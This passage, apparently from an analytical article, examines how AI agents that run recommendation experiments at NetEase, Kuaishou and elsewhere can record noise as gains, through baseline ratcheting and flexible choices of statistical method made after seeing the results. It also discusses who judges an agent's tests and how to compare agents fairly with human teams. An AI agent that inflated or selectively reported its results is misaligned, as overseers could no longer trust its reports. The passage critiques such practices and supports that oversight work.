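800 × 0.0228 ≈ 18

The average measured gain among these changes is about 0.0012, so the agent records a total gain of about 0.022 even though the model has not improved. If each change actually lowered the score by 0.0002, the agent would still accept about seven of them, making the model worse while recording a gain each time.

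The ratchet depends on the agent re-measuring the baseline. If the agent instead kept the first lucky score as the baseline, it would almost never accept later useless changes. But it would also have only about a 1% chance of accepting a real improvement of 0.001, so this is not a good solution.

In NetEase's logs, Zhang and colleagues found 1,586 completed evaluations from two parts of the app. The system had kept 3.8% of the changes in one part and 5.0% in the other, or about 70 in all. These rates are higher than the 2.3% in the invented case, but most of the gains may still not have been real, because nobody knows how noisy NetEase's measurements were. The software could have set the threshold according to the variation between repeated runs, but NetEase had switched this feature off. The paper establishes the mechanism but not how many of the roughly 70 changes were kept by luck.

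Repeating the promising runs would remove most of the problem. In the invented case, a second run of the 18 accepted changes, with the same threshold, would leave fewer than one on average:

800 × 0.0228² ≈ 0.4

Zhang and colleagues recommend such repeats and say the system should not change the baseline without an estimate of the noise. A company could also occasionally compare the current baseline directly with the original model. In the invented case, this comparison would show a difference near zero instead of 0.022.

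Kuaishou uses related safeguards in AgentX, which needs evidence from at least two independent runs before it can use a lesson from this kind of research in later rounds. A follow-up report, *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (2026), describes prioritizing models for live testing when their gains on past data are large compared with the variation between runs.

People decide what to launch at NetEase, so the ratchet's immediate effect is wasted work rather than bad launches. Nine of the system's changes had positive results in A/B tests and reached a launch review. Zhang and colleagues report that the separate gains in total time spent on content add up to 10.83%, but they warn that this sum is not an estimate of the combined effect. They give no intervals and do not say how many candidates went to live tests. If chance exaggerated each winner's gain, the sum includes all of those exaggerations.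 A comparison with users who kept the original version throughout would show the combined effect of the nine changes.

### An agent and an expert on the same app

The system that Jiang and colleagues tested at Kuaishou gives the agent more control. Before a test, people look for risks to the system, but they don't change the agent's strategy or judge its benefits.

In one trial, the agent went through five versions in eight days. Each version ran for one or two days on 10% of traffic, with a control group of the same size. The table gives the change in the value of goods sold, with intervals.

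| Version | Length | Change in sales value |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1 day | +1.1% (−3.4 to 5.6) |
| Agent 2 | 1 day | +2.6% (0.2 to 4.9) |
| Agent 3 | 2 days | +2.9% (0.4 to 5.4) |
| Agent 4 | 2 days | +3.3% (1.4 to 5.1) |
| Agent 5 | 2 days | +4.8% (2.4 to 7.3) |
| Expert's final version | 14 days of tuning | +2.7% (−0.2 to 5.6) |

The steady rise looks as if the agent was learning from each test, and it may have been. But the intervals overlap so much that five equally good versions could have produced similar results, apart from the neat order. The agent's last version beat the expert's by 2.15 percentage points. If these are 95% intervals and the tests were independent, the margin of error on that difference is about

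√(2.45² + 2.90²) ≈ 3.8 points

so the trial does not show that the agent's version was better than the expert's. It gives somewhat better evidence that the agent worked faster, since the expert needed ten rounds over 14 days, although this was a single contest.

Jiang and colleagues also stress that the final version improved all four guardrail metrics. The four estimates were positive, but every interval included zero. The interval for live-stream sales, for example, ran from a 0.4% fall to a 2% rise. A guardrail test should show that serious harm is unlikely, which a positive estimate with a wide interval may not do.

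Two days is short for a test of this kind. *RedMall* (2026) reports tests of a recommendation model that lasted at least seven days, and *UGR* (2026) reports that the shopping platform Taobao tested another for more than 14 days. A two-day test can compare versions fairly because both run on the same days. But weekday shoppers may respond differently from weekend shoppers, and some users click on a new arrangement only because it is new. The agent could still use short tests to choose between versions, then test the winner for two weeks on new users before anyone relies on the size of the gain.

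### Who decides whether a change worked

The six systems give agents very different amounts of authority.

| System | Who chooses changes for live tests | Who judges the result |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's agent | Employees | Employees, with numbers from fixed code |
| AutoLR | Engineers, from the agent's candidates | People at a launch review |
| YouTube's system | The agent | Engineers, after the agent has ranked the candidates |
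| AgentX | The agent, subject to human review | The agent, then a launch review |
| PILOT | The agent proposes and fixed code checks permissions | Fixed code |
| A/B Agent | The agent, after people check for risks | The agent |

An engineer who reviews a single winning result cannot tell whether it came from one test or from 200. Before approving it, the engineer therefore needs the full list of tests, including the ones that the agent stopped.

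AgentX gives the agent flexibility in judging tests, even though the criteria look strict. A change needs a statistically significant effect of a minimum size, and people take over the decision if it moderately harms a guardrail metric. But the agent can switch between statistical methods depending on what data are available, shorten or move the measurement period if data are missing, and extend a test instead of accepting or rejecting the change. Each of these choices can be reasonable, but making them after seeing the results raises the risk of false positives in the same way as peeking.

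### Seven wins out of seven

In August 2026, EMARKETER's *How AI-powered experimentation is transforming ecommerce optimization* reported on a former head of an online retailer who had built a system of agents that designs, runs and analyses website tests. All seven of the system's tests had succeeded, compared with a typical success rate of about 30%. Drew Marconi, the chief executive of Intelligems, called the system's creator "the all-time leader in win rate on tests". The article does not say what counted as a win, how many customers took part or how long the tests ran.

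If each test had a 30% chance of success, the chance of seven wins in a row would be

0.3⁷ ≈ 0.0002

or about 1 in 4,600. That seems to rule out luck, but the calculation assumes that this system and everybody else used the same definition of a win. Suppose that each test compares five new versions of a page with the original, and the agent declares a win if any of the five is ahead at the end. If all six versions are equally good, a new version will come first five times out of six, so the chance of seven wins is

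(5/6)⁷ ≈ 0.28

A system that never improved anything would therefore have a perfect record more than a quarter of the time. Under a strict rule, even a very good agent would find a perfect record hard to get. Companies often plan a test to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, so seven changes that all worked would all show significant gains only about 21% of the time.

Marconi also chose this case because its record was the best he had seen. If thousands of people run series of tests, some will have remarkable streaks by chance. The system may also have had an easy job, such as fixing obvious faults on a neglected website. That would be valuable to the owner but would not require much skill at finding causes.

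The easiest way to check for a lax rule is an A/A test, which compares two identical versions of a page. If the system counts only significant gains at the usual 5% level as wins, it should declare a win in about 2.5% of such tests. If it declares one in half of them, its seven wins are very weak evidence of real improvement. The owner could also retest the seven winning changes on new customers, with the metric, sample size and end date fixed in advance. Most real improvements should appear again, although some may fall short of significance by chance. To show that the agent has more skill than people, the owner would have to give a human team the same website and rule.

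### Comparing agents with human teams

AgentX's report compares one of its workers, a continuously running copy of the system, with one engineer. The worker produced 1.1 launchable changes a week and the engineer 0.08, but only 2.7% of the system's ideas led to a launch, compared with 5.1% of the engineer's. The engineer's launches also seem to have had larger effects. Judging from the report's figures, each added about 0.21% to the time people spent on the app, compared with about 0.07% for each of the agents' launches in the main feed.

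These figures are consistent with an agent that outperforms engineers mainly by trying more things. This can be a good strategy, since each worker raised total app time almost four times as much per week as an engineer did. But it takes up more users and more space on the testing platform, and the comparison does not account for either. The comparison also leaves out the work of the people who reviewed the agent's ideas, and the engineers had no such system to carry out their own. Some of the advantage could come from faster coding rather than a better understanding of what users respond to.

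Reports also differ in how openly they describe weak evidence. *RecSys Factory* (2026), which covers a system used in three lines of business, reports gains of 10% to 31% and 14% to 45% across several groups of users. It also states that these ranges have no intervals within groups and no correction for the number of comparisons, and that one of its three cases rests on a single session. These details make the report much easier to judge. Companies with the worst results have little reason to publish, so the average company that tries an agent may do worse than these reports suggest.

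A company could compare an agent with a human team fairly by listing business problems and assigning each at random to one or the other. Both would get the same number of users, the same coding software and the same rule for success. The company would count every test, repeat the winning ones on new users and add up the gains that remained. Asking both sides for predictions before each test, as with the vending machine prices, would help show whether the agent understood causes or just tried more changes.
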